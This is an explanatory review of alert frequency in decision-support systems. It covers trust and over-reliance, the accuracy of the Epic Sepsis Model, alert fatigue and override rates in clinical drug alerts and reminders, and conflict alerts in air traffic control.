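# How often an AI system should offer advice: over-trust, under-trust and annoyance in operational decision support

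## What goes wrong when a system advises too often, or is trusted too much

Decision support is equipment or software that advises or warns a person who makes the final decision. Hospitals, air traffic control rooms and programming tools all use it, and in each of them someone has to decide how often the system should give advice. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) describes a nurse's night shift on a hospital ward. The nurse, Susan, has just stepped into one patient's room when an alert from a "virtual nurse" sends her to another patient, who is at risk of falling. Later she checks AI-written chart summaries and orders for errors. By seven in the morning she has dealt with at least eight kinds of AI technology. Susan is a fictional composite of real nurses' experiences, and her story comes from an advocacy organization, so it illustrates this kind of work but is not evidence of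 how common such nights are.

The suggestion rate is the number of alerts, recommendations or requests that a person receives per task, case or hour. If most of Susan's alerts are needless, she may begin to dismiss them, including the one about a patient who is about to fall. If the alerts are almost always right, she may stop checking on patients who have no alert, and then nobody will be watching when the system fails to predict a fall.

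### Trust, and what people do with it

Susan trusts the system too little in one case and too much in the other, but this description is only rough, because trust is an attitude and the harm comes from behavior. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), a review that much later work builds on, define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent can be a machine or another person. In their account, beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes what a person intends to do, and circumstances then determine whether the person does it. An operator may trust an automated aid and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on.

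Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, measured how closely people's reported trust in a system matches how often they follow its advice. They asked 298 people to judge whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out, with advice from a simulated AI system that was right in 11 of the 15 cases. Participants then filled in a trust questionnaire. Those who reported more trust agreed with the advice more often, but the correlation was only 0.25, so reported trust accounted for about 6% of the variation in agreement. People who felt they knew little about the subject reported less trust but followed the advice about as much as everyone else. Nothing real was at stake, and the correlation might be different on a hospital ward. Still, counting how often nurses act on an alert is a better way to find out whether they heed it than asking how they feel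 about it.

Users can respond to a system through compliance or reliance. Compliance means acting when the system gives an alert or suggestion. Reliance means taking the system's silence to mean that nothing needs attention. Susan complies when she walks to Room 412, and she relies on the system when she passes a quiet room without looking in. One can change without the other, since a false alarm gives her a reason to doubt alerts and a missed fall gives her a reason to doubt silence (researchers have tested in aviation how separate the two are). Many researchers use "reliance" more broadly. For Lee and See it covers any use of automation, and for Spillner and colleagues it means agreeing with advice. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023) note in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* that researchers also confuse appropriate trust with appropriate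 reliance.

The standard names for these failures appear in a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley on how people use automation. Misuse is relying on automation too heavily, so that people monitor it badly or let it bias their decisions. Disuse is ignoring, silencing or switching off a system that would have helped. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a function without regard for how this affects the people left working around it. Most relevant here, they blamed disuse on false alarms, which they traced to designers who set the trade-off between false alarms and misses without considering how rare the problem was.

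Lee and See connected these failures to trust. Over-trust is trust that exceeds what the system's performance warrants, and it invites misuse. In one of their examples, the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Under-trust, which Lee and See call distrust, is trust that falls short of what performance warrants, and it invites disuse. Their examples include paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers. The aim, in their account, is appropriate reliance, where people use a system as far as its capabilities justify, so increasing trust helps only when people trust the system too little.

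Lee and See consider the resolution and specificity of trust, as well as whether its overall level matches the system's capability. Trust has good resolution if it changes by about as much as the system's capability does. Someone whose trust has poor resolution treats an alert that is right one time in eight much like one that is right half the time. Trust is specific if it is tied to a particular function or moment. Someone whose trust lacks specificity trusts a warning system as much on the tenth day of a hospital stay as in the emergency department, even if it works much better there.

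Automation complacency is checking a system less because it usually works, and so missing its failures. Automation bias is following a system's wrong advice (an error of commission) or failing to act because it gave none (an error of omission). Researchers had mostly studied the two separately until Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and argued that attention is central to each. Complacency appears when people have several things to do at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. A nurse who could double-check every reading for one patient has to check less with six, and the obvious device to check less is the one that has been right all week, which usually does no harm.

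Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it. They found automation bias in both groups too, and in teams as well as individuals, and neither training nor instructions prevented it. If these findings hold, much of the remedy has to lie in the design of the system and the work around it, including how often the system offers advice.

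### Why most alerts can be wrong

The suggestion rate depends on how common the problem is, where the designers set the threshold for showing a suggestion, and how often the system repeats itself. All three factors affect the Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released in 2018. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. The model calculates a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes, and an alert can go to staff when the score passes a cutoff that the hospital has chosen. A cutoff like this is called a display threshold. It is usually the estimated probability of a suggestion being right, or of being accepted, above which a system shows it. Epic's score is not itself a probability, but the cutoff still determines when an alert can appear.

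How many alerts will there be, and what share of them will be correct? Let *p* be the prevalence, the proportion of patients who develop sepsis. Let *Se* be the sensitivity, the proportion of those patients for whom the system raises an alert. Let *Sp* be the specificity, the proportion of all other patients for whom it stays silent. Correct alerts then go to *p* × *Se* of all patients. False alerts go to (1 − *p*) × (1 − *Sp*) of them. Adding the two gives the alert rate, and dividing the correct alerts by that sum gives the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct:

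Alert rate = *p* × *Se* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *Sp*)

Positive predictive value = (*p* × *Se*) ÷ alert rate

In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the original model on 38,455 hospitalizations from 2018 and 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 7% of them. The researchers used a threshold score of 6, within the range Epic recommended. Patient Safety Solutions' *EPIC Sepsis Prediction Tool Falls Short* (2021) reports a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%.

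Of 1,000 such patients, 70 develop sepsis. The model flags 23 of them and misses 47. It also wrongly flags 17% of the other 930, or 158 patients. Staff therefore receive alerts about 181 patients, 18% of the total, and 23 of those alerts (13%) are correct. (The published figure, from unrounded counts, is 12%.) Most alerts are wrong despite the model's 83% specificity because patients without sepsis outnumber those with it by about 13 to one.

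The absence of an alert was also weak evidence that a patient did not have sepsis. The model raised no alert for 819 of the 1,000 patients, and 47 of those 819 had sepsis, a little under 6%, compared with 7% of all patients. The published negative predictive value, the share of patients without an alert who were free of sepsis, was 95%, but a system that never raised an alert would have scored 93%. Staff who dismissed the alerts would have lost a weak signal, while those who relied on the absence of an alert would have gained almost no information and missed two-thirds of the cases.

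### Moving the threshold

To estimate whether another cutoff would have served the hospital better, suppose that the scores of patients with and without sepsis form two bell curves of equal width, just far enough apart to reproduce the measured 33% and 83%. This simplification is fair, because it implies that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis would outscore a randomly chosen patient without it 64% of the time, and the Michigan researchers measured 63%. This percentage is called the area under the curve, or AUC. Random guessing would give 50% and a perfect model 100%. Moving the cutoff along the two curves gives the following results per 1,000 patients. Only the second row is a measurement.

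| Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct alerts | False alerts | Missed cases | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 91% | 14 | 81 | 56 | 15% |
| 33% | 83% | 23 | 158 | 47 | 13% |
| 60% | 60% | 42 | 369 | 28 | 10% |
| 80% | 37% | 56 | 584 | 14 | 9% |

As the threshold falls, each extra patient found brings more false alerts. Moving from the first row to the second finds nine more patients but adds 77 false alerts, between eight and nine per extra patient. Moving from the third to the fourth finds 14 more but adds 215, or about 15 per extra patient. A hospital that raised the threshold to spare its nurses would have cut the alerts by almost half, but about six in seven of the remaining alerts would still have been false. With a model this weak, the threshold affects the number of alerts much more than their accuracy.

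Epic disputed the Michigan conclusions. Its own figures, as Aquino reported them, showed a positive predictive value of 16% at a threshold of 4% and 50% at a threshold of 40%, a far steeper improvement than the table suggests. Some of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers granted that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but objected that it defined sepsis by billing codes alone. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic also argued that a low threshold suits a rapid response team and a higher one suits attending physicians and nurses. This is reasonable, because a team whose whole job is to look for deteriorating patients can handle more false alarms than a nurse who has to interrupt other work to check each one.

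Designers sometimes give up sensitivity on purpose. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes an emergency department where an earlier screening process had produced so many false positives that clinicians disengaged from it. For the replacement, the team chose a cutoff to avoid alert fatigue, a drop in responsiveness that people attribute to many alerts. They had aimed to catch 80% of cases but accepted 76%.

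Prevalence can matter as much as the quality of the model. *Sepsis Prediction for the General Ward Setting* reports on a different system with a sensitivity of 69.7%, more than double that of Epic's model in Michigan, and a similar specificity of 81.4%. Only 11% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, because sepsis occurred in only 557 of 17,441 hospital encounters, or 3.2%. At a prevalence of 7%, 22% of the patients flagged by the same system would have had sepsis.

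### The newer model, and the effect of repetition

In 2022, Epic released a successor to the version that Michigan tested. The new version uses a different statistical method and can be adjusted to each hospital's own past data. In August 2025, by Epic's count, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals used the new version, and more than 100 organizations still used the old one. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports these figures, along with a test of the new version on 227,091 encounters in four American health systems.

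The new model is clearly better. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. With thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new model had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old model. The threshold needed to do this ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a single default threshold would have produced very different suggestion rates in different hospitals.

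At Michigan, one of the four sites, specificity was 83%, the same as in 2021, and sensitivity had risen from 33% to 60%. The positive predictive value was still only 13%, meaning that about one alert in eight was correct. As the formula shows, this value was low because prevalence was only 4.1%. The newer study had a lower prevalence because it used a different definition of sepsis and left out some early cases. The two studies are therefore not a clean before-and-after comparison, but nurses still have to answer alerts at whatever prevalence they face.

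All these figures count each patient once, but staff may receive many alerts about the same patient because the system keeps recalculating the score. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran the new model silently in three Massachusetts hospitals and scored it both per patient and hour by hour. Per patient, 14.5% of alerts were correct, or six false alerts for each true one. In the hourly scoring, an alert was correct only if sepsis followed within the next eight hours, and the share fell to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one. The hourly figure is closer to what a clinician on shift would experience, but it is more pessimistic by design because an alert that comes ten hours early counts as false.

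Wong and colleagues recommend muting the system for a while after each alert. They calculated that eight hours of silence would substantially reduce the number of alerts, though it could not make them more accurate. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC in their hour-by-hour analysis fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. They think this happens because early false alerts, which are common in patients who later develop sepsis, silence the system when a warning would be useful. Their calculation does not account for clinicians who remember the first alert and keep watching the patient, and they used the model without local adjustment, so the harm in practice may well be smaller. Even so, a nurse who does not know that the system is muted may take its silence as a sign that the patient is doing well.

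### The cost of being right

A system with no false alerts could still advise too often, because correct advice also takes time to read. The annoyance cost of a suggestion is the time, broken concentration and irritation it causes, whether or not it is right. If each of the 181 alerts in the Michigan example took two minutes to read and assess, the staff would spend about six hours on them, including 46 minutes on the correct ones. Perfect specificity would save all but those 46 minutes.

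Whether those minutes are well spent depends on whether the alert tells people something new. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a study of the original version in two Houston emergency departments, found a median lead time of zero minutes, so the typical correct alert came no earlier than the sepsis itself. *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (University of Michigan, 2024) reports that the model looked accurate partly because evaluations included predictions made after patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis, when their clinicians already suspected it. Such an alert counts as a success in the positive predictive value, but a doctor who ordered a blood culture an hour earlier learns nothing new from it and still has to close it.

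The acceptance rate, the share of displayed suggestions that a person takes up, doesn't help much either. It can be high because the advice is good or because nobody is checking it any more. It also leaves out what the person was doing when the suggestion arrived. Susan's alert about Room 412 may have been correct, and she may have been right to go, but the patient in Room 403 still had to wait while she did.

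## Reminders and drug alerts in primary-care clinics

A family doctor who opens a patient's electronic record may see reminders that the patient is due for a flu vaccine and a cholesterol test. When the doctor prescribes a drug, an alert may warn of an allergy or a dangerous interaction with another drug. Clinicians override most of these messages, meaning they carry on without doing what the message recommends. The usual explanation is alert fatigue, but Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) point out in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* that researchers had defined the term poorly and hardly tested the proposed explanations for it.

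Ancker and colleagues studied 112 clinicians (93 physicians and 19 nurse practitioners) at a network of safety-net health centers in and around New York City. Between January 2010 and June 2013, the clinicians received 1,266,325 reminders and 326,203 drug alerts in 430,803 patient visits. The median clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit and more than 4,000 a year, and accepted about a fifth of them. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts.

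The system had 126 reminders, each with its own trigger, such as a diagnosis or the time since the last test, so no single display threshold produced this suggestion rate. A patient who met the conditions for five reminders could set off all five as soon as the clinician opened the record.

### Overload or desensitization

Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations for why clinicians ignore alerts. One is cognitive overload, in which clinicians receive more information than they have the time or attention to sort, so they ignore useful messages along with the rest. The other is desensitization, in which people stop responding to an alert because they have seen it so often. Both could be true at once, but they call for different remedies. Clinics should respond to overload by removing uninformative alerts or simplifying the work, and to desensitization by retiring old alerts or changing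 how they look.

If overload were the cause, acceptance should be lower among clinicians with more work, sicker patients, more messages per encounter or more uninformative messages. Nobody could read over a million messages to judge which were informative, so the researchers counted repeats, meaning messages that the same clinician received again for the same patient in the same year. Repeats made up 26% of the median clinician's reminders and 32% of the drug alerts. (The paper's abstract has these two the wrong way round.)

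The table compares the share of reminders accepted by clinicians above and below the median on each measure.

| Measure | Above the median | Below the median |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders per encounter | 15.8% | 26.7% |
| Share of reminders that were repeats | 17.0% | 25.4% |
| Average number of illnesses per patient | 18.9% | 23.5% |
| Encounters per year | 21.8% | 20.6% |

After adjustment for the other measures, acceptance was 30% lower for each additional reminder per encounter and 10% lower for each five-point rise in the percentage of repeats. These are relative changes, so a 30% fall lowers an acceptance rate from 20% to 14%. The link between acceptance and sicker patients narrowly lost statistical significance. Clinicians with heavier workloads, measured by encounters, accepted reminders about as often as those with lighter ones.

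Clinicians with many repeats accepted 0.3% of drug alerts, and clinicians with few repeats accepted 0.4%. This resembles the pattern for reminders, but the drug-alert data are much less informative because acceptance was so close to zero that a drop would be hard to detect. Nurse practitioners accepted drug alerts more than four times as often as physicians did, but still overrode about 99 in every 100.

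To test for desensitization, Ancker and colleagues tracked how 46 clinicians responded to six newly introduced reminders. If clinicians were getting used to a reminder, acceptance should have peaked soon after its launch and then dropped. Only one reminder, for flu vaccines in patients over 65, followed this pattern, probably because patients who came in late in the season had already been vaccinated elsewhere. The researchers concluded that their data did not support desensitization. However, six reminders is a small sample, and these clinicians were already receiving thousands of messages a year. The researchers acknowledge that the clinicians may have become used to reminders in general before the study could observe it.

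### Other reasons for low acceptance

The 30% figure comes from comparing clinicians with one another, not from adding reminders and measuring the effect. Clinicians who average five reminders per encounter probably differ in other ways from those who average two.

Two of the paper's results suggest that such differences matter. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per encounter accepted reminders more often, by a factor of 1.9 for each additional alert. Clinicians who received more reminders also accepted slightly more of their drug alerts. If the total number of messages were overloading clinicians, acceptance should have fallen in both cases. Ancker and colleagues suspect that an unmeasured factor explains the first result, perhaps that some clinicians had more patients on many drugs. That is plausible, but if unmeasured differences can nearly double acceptance, they could also account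 for some of the 30% fall.

Low acceptance may also cause high numbers of reminders. If a clinician ignores a reminder about an overdue test, the test stays overdue and the reminder may well return at the next visit. Clinicians who accept few reminders would then receive more of them, including more repeats, even if the number of reminders did not affect their attention. Clinicians overrode 88% of repeats when they had overridden the reminder the first time, compared with 52% when they had first accepted it.

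Showing a reminder more often can lower its acceptance rate even if staff use it as much as before. *A Closer Look at the "Right" Format for Clinical Decision Support* describes a reminder that appeared 1.12 times per patient before a redesign and 4.92 times after it. Staff clicked its link 0.67 times per patient in both periods, so clicks per showing fell from 60% to 14%. That drop could be mistaken for severe alert fatigue. The extra showings added annoyance without increasing use of the link.

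Some repeated alerts are informative. A doctor who puts off a cancer screening reminder in March because the patient has a fever may be glad to see it again in June. Ancker and colleagues had good reason to use repeats as a proxy for uninformative alerts, since earlier studies had found repeated alerts less likely to be relevant, but they could not check how well the proxy worked in their own data.

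### Studies that disagree

Two of the studies that Ancker and colleagues cite found no link between the number of alerts and the share overridden. One is a 2006 review of 17 papers, reprinted in van der Sijs's *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2009). The reviewers compared whole systems and warned that they may have missed a link because so few studies reported the numbers. The other, *Drug interaction alert override rates in the Meaningful Use era* (Bryant, Fletcher and Payne, 2014), covered 461 hospital physicians over four days. The physicians overrode 93% of 2,455 alerts, and the number each received explained only 3% of the variation in override rates. Bryant and colleagues concluded that alert fatigue did not seem to contribute to the overrides. But the physicians saw an average of 1.3 alerts a day, or about five each over the study, so it was poorly suited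 to detecting the effects of large numbers of alerts.

*Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, a study of alerts about drugs that can harm the kidneys, agrees better with Ancker and colleagues. Prescribers who received 20 or fewer of these alerts in three years overrode 70% on average, while those who received more overrode 90.5%. This study also compares different prescribers, whose patients may differ. Ancker and colleagues cite stronger evidence from a randomized trial of public health messages, in which each additional message a week lowered the odds that recipients remembered what a message said by 41%. The trial measured recall rather than acceptance, but because it was randomized, differences between the recipients' patients could not have produced the result.

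The main contrary evidence on desensitization is a study by Embi and Leonard (2012), *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts*. They sent 178 physicians alerts about patients who might be eligible for a clinical trial and tracked their responses for 36 weeks. The response rate began at about 50% and fell by 2.7% in each time period. Ancker and colleagues describe this as a weekly decline, but *Study: Clinical Trial Alerts in EHRs Have Limitations* (Health Data Management) and *EHR alerts help recruit patients for clinical trials* (Fierce Healthcare) both give the period as two weeks. Two weeks fits the results better, because a 2.7% fall every week would have left a response rate of about 19% at the end, while the same fall every two weeks would have left about 31%, nearer to the 35% that the researchers measured.

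The physicians in this study received only 907 alerts in total, about five each, so overload from these alerts is unlikely to explain the decline. Referrals to the trial fell from 33% to 9%, faster than responses did. Some physicians may have run out of patients willing to take part, much as the flu reminders ran out of unvaccinated patients.

Studies over longer periods also show override rates rising. Cha, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, followed 993 doctors at a Seoul hospital through the first 18 months of a new system, which displayed 2.7 million alerts as text in the order form instead of as pop-ups. The override rate began to rise at month 12 and averaged 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first 12. The increase was larger among doctors who received more alerts. Topaz, Seger and colleagues (2015), in *High Override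 Rate for Opioid Drug-allergy Interaction Alerts*, found that the override rate for opioid allergy alerts at two Boston hospitals rose over a decade and reached 89.7% in 2013.

These trends do not prove desensitization, because rules, staff and patients all change over periods this long. But they make the negative result from six reminders less convincing, particularly if people take a year to get used to a system. The Seoul results also suggest that the number of alerts and the passage of time may act together. If so, a clinic would gain little by deciding which of the two theories is right before removing unneeded alerts.

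### If the 30% fall were causal

Suppose that each additional reminder really did make a clinician 30% less likely to accept any of them. How many reminders should a clinic then show? If *n* is the number shown per encounter and *a* is a constant that sets the overall level of acceptance, then:

Accepted reminders per encounter = *a* × *n* × 0.7ⁿ

Going from *n* reminders to *n* + 1 multiplies the number shown by (*n* + 1) ÷ *n* and the acceptance rate by 0.7. A third reminder raises the total accepted by 5% (1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05), and a fourth lowers it by 7% (1.33 × 0.7 = 0.93). The total peaks at three reminders, close to the 3.2 the median clinician was receiving. The next table uses the value of *a* that makes acceptance at 3.2 reminders equal the median clinician's 19.4%.

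| Reminders per encounter | Acceptance rate | Accepted per 100 encounters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43 |
| 2 | 30% | 60 |
| 3 | 21% | 63 |
| 4 | 15% | 58 |
| 5 | 10% | 51 |
| 6 | 7% | 43 |

Telling clinics to show three reminders would be a mistake. As explained above, the 30% fall may not be causal. Even if it is, the 95% confidence interval runs from 18% to 40% per reminder, which puts the peak anywhere between two and five reminders. The statistical model also applied the same percentage fall to every added reminder, so the shape of the curve is an assumption that nobody has checked by observing the curve directly.

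A more basic problem is that the formula treats all reminders as equally worth accepting. A clinic that cut back to three would presumably keep its three most useful ones, so acceptance would depend on which ones it kept. A patient with diabetes who has missed four important tests may need four reminders, while a healthy patient may need none. The formula also ignores the reader's time. Going from two reminders to three adds 100 reminders per 100 encounters, but only three more are accepted, so a clinic that gave much weight to each interruption would stop well before the peak.

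Other messages stop being useful after a different number of repeats. *Provider interaction with an electronic health record notification* studied a notification about advance care planning, which means discussing what care a patient would want if seriously ill. It reports that notifications after the fifth led to no further documented conversations or referrals to a related study.

### Is an override a mistake?

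A doctor who overrides a pointless alert has done the right thing, so a low acceptance rate is not always the failure it has seemed so far. Override rates alone don't show whether doctors were right to override, and the most familiar figures are not very reliable even as measures of how often they do.

Ancker and colleagues, like many others, write that clinicians override 49% to 96% of alerts. The range comes from the 2006 review that van der Sijs reprints. The 49% is the first rate in a five-year series on allergy alerts at a Boston hospital, where the rate later reached 73%. The 96% is for alerts about medium-severity drug interactions in Boston primary care. The range therefore mixes different kinds of alerts, and it omits lower rates from the same table in the review, including 27% for serious overdose warnings in one hospital.

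Override rates also depend on which alerts are studied and how responses are counted. At the Seoul hospital, Cha and colleagues found an override rate of 61.9%. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support System* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) later reported 92.9% in the same hospital's emergency department. The researchers had picked 20 alerts that doctors often overrode, which raised the figure, and the hospital had changed its drug database between the studies. They also found that many doctors who deleted an order after an alert placed the same order again within 48 hours. The log had counted these alerts as accepted.

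Judging whether the overrides were right is harder, because someone has to read the patient's chart. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that between 29.4% and 100% of overrides were appropriate. Some of its figures for individual studies need checking against the originals. It gives override rates of both 53.4% and 60% for one primary-care study, *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight and colleagues, 2013). The correct rate is 60%, because Slight and colleagues found that prescribers accepted 40% of 24,849 interaction alerts. The review also lists 63.5% of overrides as appropriate in a 2003 study from Boston. This seems to be the share of *alerts* that were valid, since van der Sijs gives 36.5% as the false-positive rate and adds that reviewers agreed with 95.6% of decisions to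 override a valid alert.

The type of alert explains much of the remaining spread. In every study for which Poly and colleagues report allergy alerts separately, reviewers judged at least 83% of the overrides appropriate. Slight and colleagues judged 68% of interaction overrides appropriate, in a sample drawn from the 62 prescribers who overrode most often. Many of the inappropriate ones exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure. Reviewers examined 289 overrides of the outpatient kidney alerts and judged only 29% appropriate. A clinic that silenced all its alerts because doctors override them would lose much more with the kidney alerts than with the allergy alerts.

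A high share of appropriate overrides can also conceal poor handling of the alerts that matter. Park and colleagues reviewed 382 alerts and judged 92.4% of the physicians' responses appropriate. But only 28 of the alerts were clinically relevant, a positive predictive value of about 7%, and physicians responded inappropriately to 15 of those. They scored well overall because ignoring an alert was nearly always correct. The split could easily be different elsewhere, since 28 alerts is a small number and the reviewers agreed with one another only fairly well about the responses. Still, an older study in the 2006 review found something similar with dose warnings for kidney patients, where doctors overrode 48% of the correct warnings.

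In three studies in that review, adverse events followed 2.3%, 2.5% and 6% of overridden alerts. Preventable events followed 0.8% of overrides in one of the two studies that assessed preventability, and none in the other. Because the typical override is harmless, a doctor's own experience will give little reason to stop overriding alerts.

Prescribers at a large hospital in Alabama overrode 98.9% of 101,492 drug allergy alerts in 2023, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026). Only about a tenth of the alerts were for the exact drug listed as the patient's allergy, and the rest were for related drugs. In 70% of cases the patient had received the drug before, which is often a good reason to override. But prescribers also overrode 98.8% of alerts for patients with no record of having received the drug,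 and 98.5% of alerts where the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening. In Lee and See's terms, their trust had almost no resolution. Physicians told the researchers that they often knew an alert was coming and picked a meaningless reason to get past it.

### What happened when hospitals cut alerts

If false alerts teach people to ignore true ones, removing the false ones should make people pay attention again. Ancker and colleagues cite a pediatric hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant interaction alerts. The drop may not mean that pharmacists paid more attention, because removing alerts that everyone overrode could lower the rate this much on its own.

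*Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* describes a larger cut at a hospital where 81% of the physicians surveyed felt overwhelmed by the volume of alerts and 55% admitted to dismissing them unread. The hospital removed two types of non-critical alert, about 13,000 alerts a month, and prescribing did not change significantly. This is good evidence that the removed alerts were not useful, but it gives no sign that physicians used the attention they saved to act on the remaining alerts.

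Hospitals can label alerts by seriousness instead of removing them. When van der Sijs and colleagues at a hospital in Rotterdam added these labels to the text of each alert, doctors were better informed but overrode more alerts. The labels may have worked as intended if the additional overrides were of minor alerts. Van der Sijs also asked doctors and hospital pharmacists whether the hospital could turn off 24 frequently overridden interaction alerts for everyone, and concluded that there was limited scope to do so safely.

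The best evidence for filtering alerts comes from intensive care. The review *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* reports that doctors there override about 90% of interaction alerts, and that 84% of those overrides seem appropriate. *The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care* (Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomized trial with 9,887 patients in nine Dutch units, which switched in random order to showing alerts only for high-risk drug combinations. After adjustment for differences between units and patients, doctors gave 12% fewer of those combinations. Healthcare in Europe's *Reducing high-risk drug combinations in the ICU* reported that patients also spent less time in intensive care, and that staff monitored them better when a risky combination was unavoidable.

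One of the researchers concluded that fewer and more relevant alerts make a system more valuable. The trial is better evidence for relevance than for fewer alerts, because only five of the nine units had used interaction alerts before and the new system added them in the other four. The overall 12% combines results from both groups of units. It also measures what doctors prescribed, and a shorter stay is only indirect evidence that fewer patients came to harm.

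Another randomized trial did measure harm, but it studied a different kind of warning. *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment* tested whether wards could cut back on alarms that sound when a patient at risk of falling gets up. On wards that had used the alarms heavily, the rate of falls with reduced use was no worse than with usual care, within the margin the trial allowed. It remained uncertain whether wards could safely stop using the alarms altogether.

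An alert that interrupts can be worth having if it comes at the right moment and recommends something specific. *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing* compares a period when an alert about sinus infections ran silently in outpatient clinics with a period when it appeared on screen. The share of patients who received the best antibiotic treatment rose from 7% to 30%. Clinicians spent a median of seven seconds on each alert, or very roughly six hours in total for 3,037 alerts. The comparison was not randomized, but supportive care for the same illness, which the alert was not meant to affect, hardly changed.

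Masud and colleagues suggest that hospitals could suppress 52% to 70% of the allergy alerts in Alabama by automatically checking whether the patient has already taken the drug. The lower figure counts only patients who took it after the allergy was recorded. The researchers have not tested this filter, and a past dose does not prove that the drug is safe, so a trial would have to count allergic reactions as well as clicks. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) describes a more general procedure, developed at the Mayo Clinic, for finding malfunctioning alerts while keeping those that improve care.

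Whether anyone removes an alert depends partly on who decides that it has failed. In interviews for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, clinicians considered an alert successful if it changed treatment or helped patients. Administrators considered it successful if it worked as designed and helped the hospital comply with regulations or respond to a safety incident. Fierce Healthcare mentions research suggesting that suppliers deliberately set alerts to appear too often in order to avoid liability. Doctors have to close these extra alerts, while suppliers and administrators would have to answer for a warning that never appeared.

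## Conflict alerts in air traffic control and the effect of false alarms

Air traffic control is a better setting than drug prescribing for testing whether false alerts lead people to ignore true ones. Doctors are often right to override a drug alert, so the effect is hard to detect from override rates. In air traffic control, radar records show whether two aircraft were really on course to come too close, and voice recordings show what the controller did about it and when.

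Controllers keep aircraft at least a set distance apart. Aircraft that come closer have lost separation, even if they are still miles apart. A conflict alert warns the controller that two aircraft are about to lose separation, typically with red letters beside both aircraft on the radar screen and, in some control rooms, a sound. A second warning, the Minimum Safe Altitude Warning, comes on when an aircraft is about to fly too low over terrain or an obstacle such as an antenna.

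### Why early warnings are often false

The programs behind these alerts are complicated, but they share a few steps, which Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007) describe in *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*. They wrote the report for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States. The software projects each aircraft's path forward for a set period, called the look-ahead time, and calculates how far apart the aircraft would be at each point. If that distance reaches the required minimum at any point, the alert comes on.

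The look-ahead time has to be long enough for the controller to notice the alert, read the aircraft's altitudes, choose a solution and radio the pilot, and for the pilot to carry it out. A radio exchange about a maneuver lasts about 11 seconds on average, and an aircraft set up for landing needs another 10 to 12 seconds to level off and start climbing. An alert therefore needs a look-ahead time of at least 20 seconds, and probably longer, to make any difference.

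The further ahead conflict alert software predicts, the more often it is wrong, because it has no information about what the pilots are about to do. Allendoerfer and colleagues give the example of two aircraft flying toward the same point from opposite directions, one of which will turn 20 degrees left in 12 seconds. The software has no access to the flight plan, so it gives an alert for a conflict that the turn will prevent.

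An aircraft at 480 knots covers eight nautical miles a minute. If it turns 20 degrees, it will be 1.4 nautical miles to the side of its projected path after 30 seconds and 5.5 after two minutes. Controllers commonly keep aircraft at cruising altitude at least five nautical miles apart, so a two-minute projection can be wrong by more than the minimum separation.

A shorter look-ahead time would avoid many of these false alerts, but more of the true ones would come too late to prevent a loss of separation. The FAA accepts many false alerts because a missed conflict could end in a collision, while a false alert leads to a look at the screen or an unnecessary turn. The only way to reduce both kinds of error is to give the software better information. Prototype systems that account for where pilots intend to fly have produced fewer false alerts and warned controllers earlier.

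### The cry-wolf effect in the laboratory

The cry-wolf effect is a tendency to ignore true alarms, or respond to them slowly, after many false ones. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) observed that operators often respond this way when most warnings are false, and they connected the effect to the rarity of danger. When danger is rare, as with sepsis, even a good detector gives mostly false warnings.

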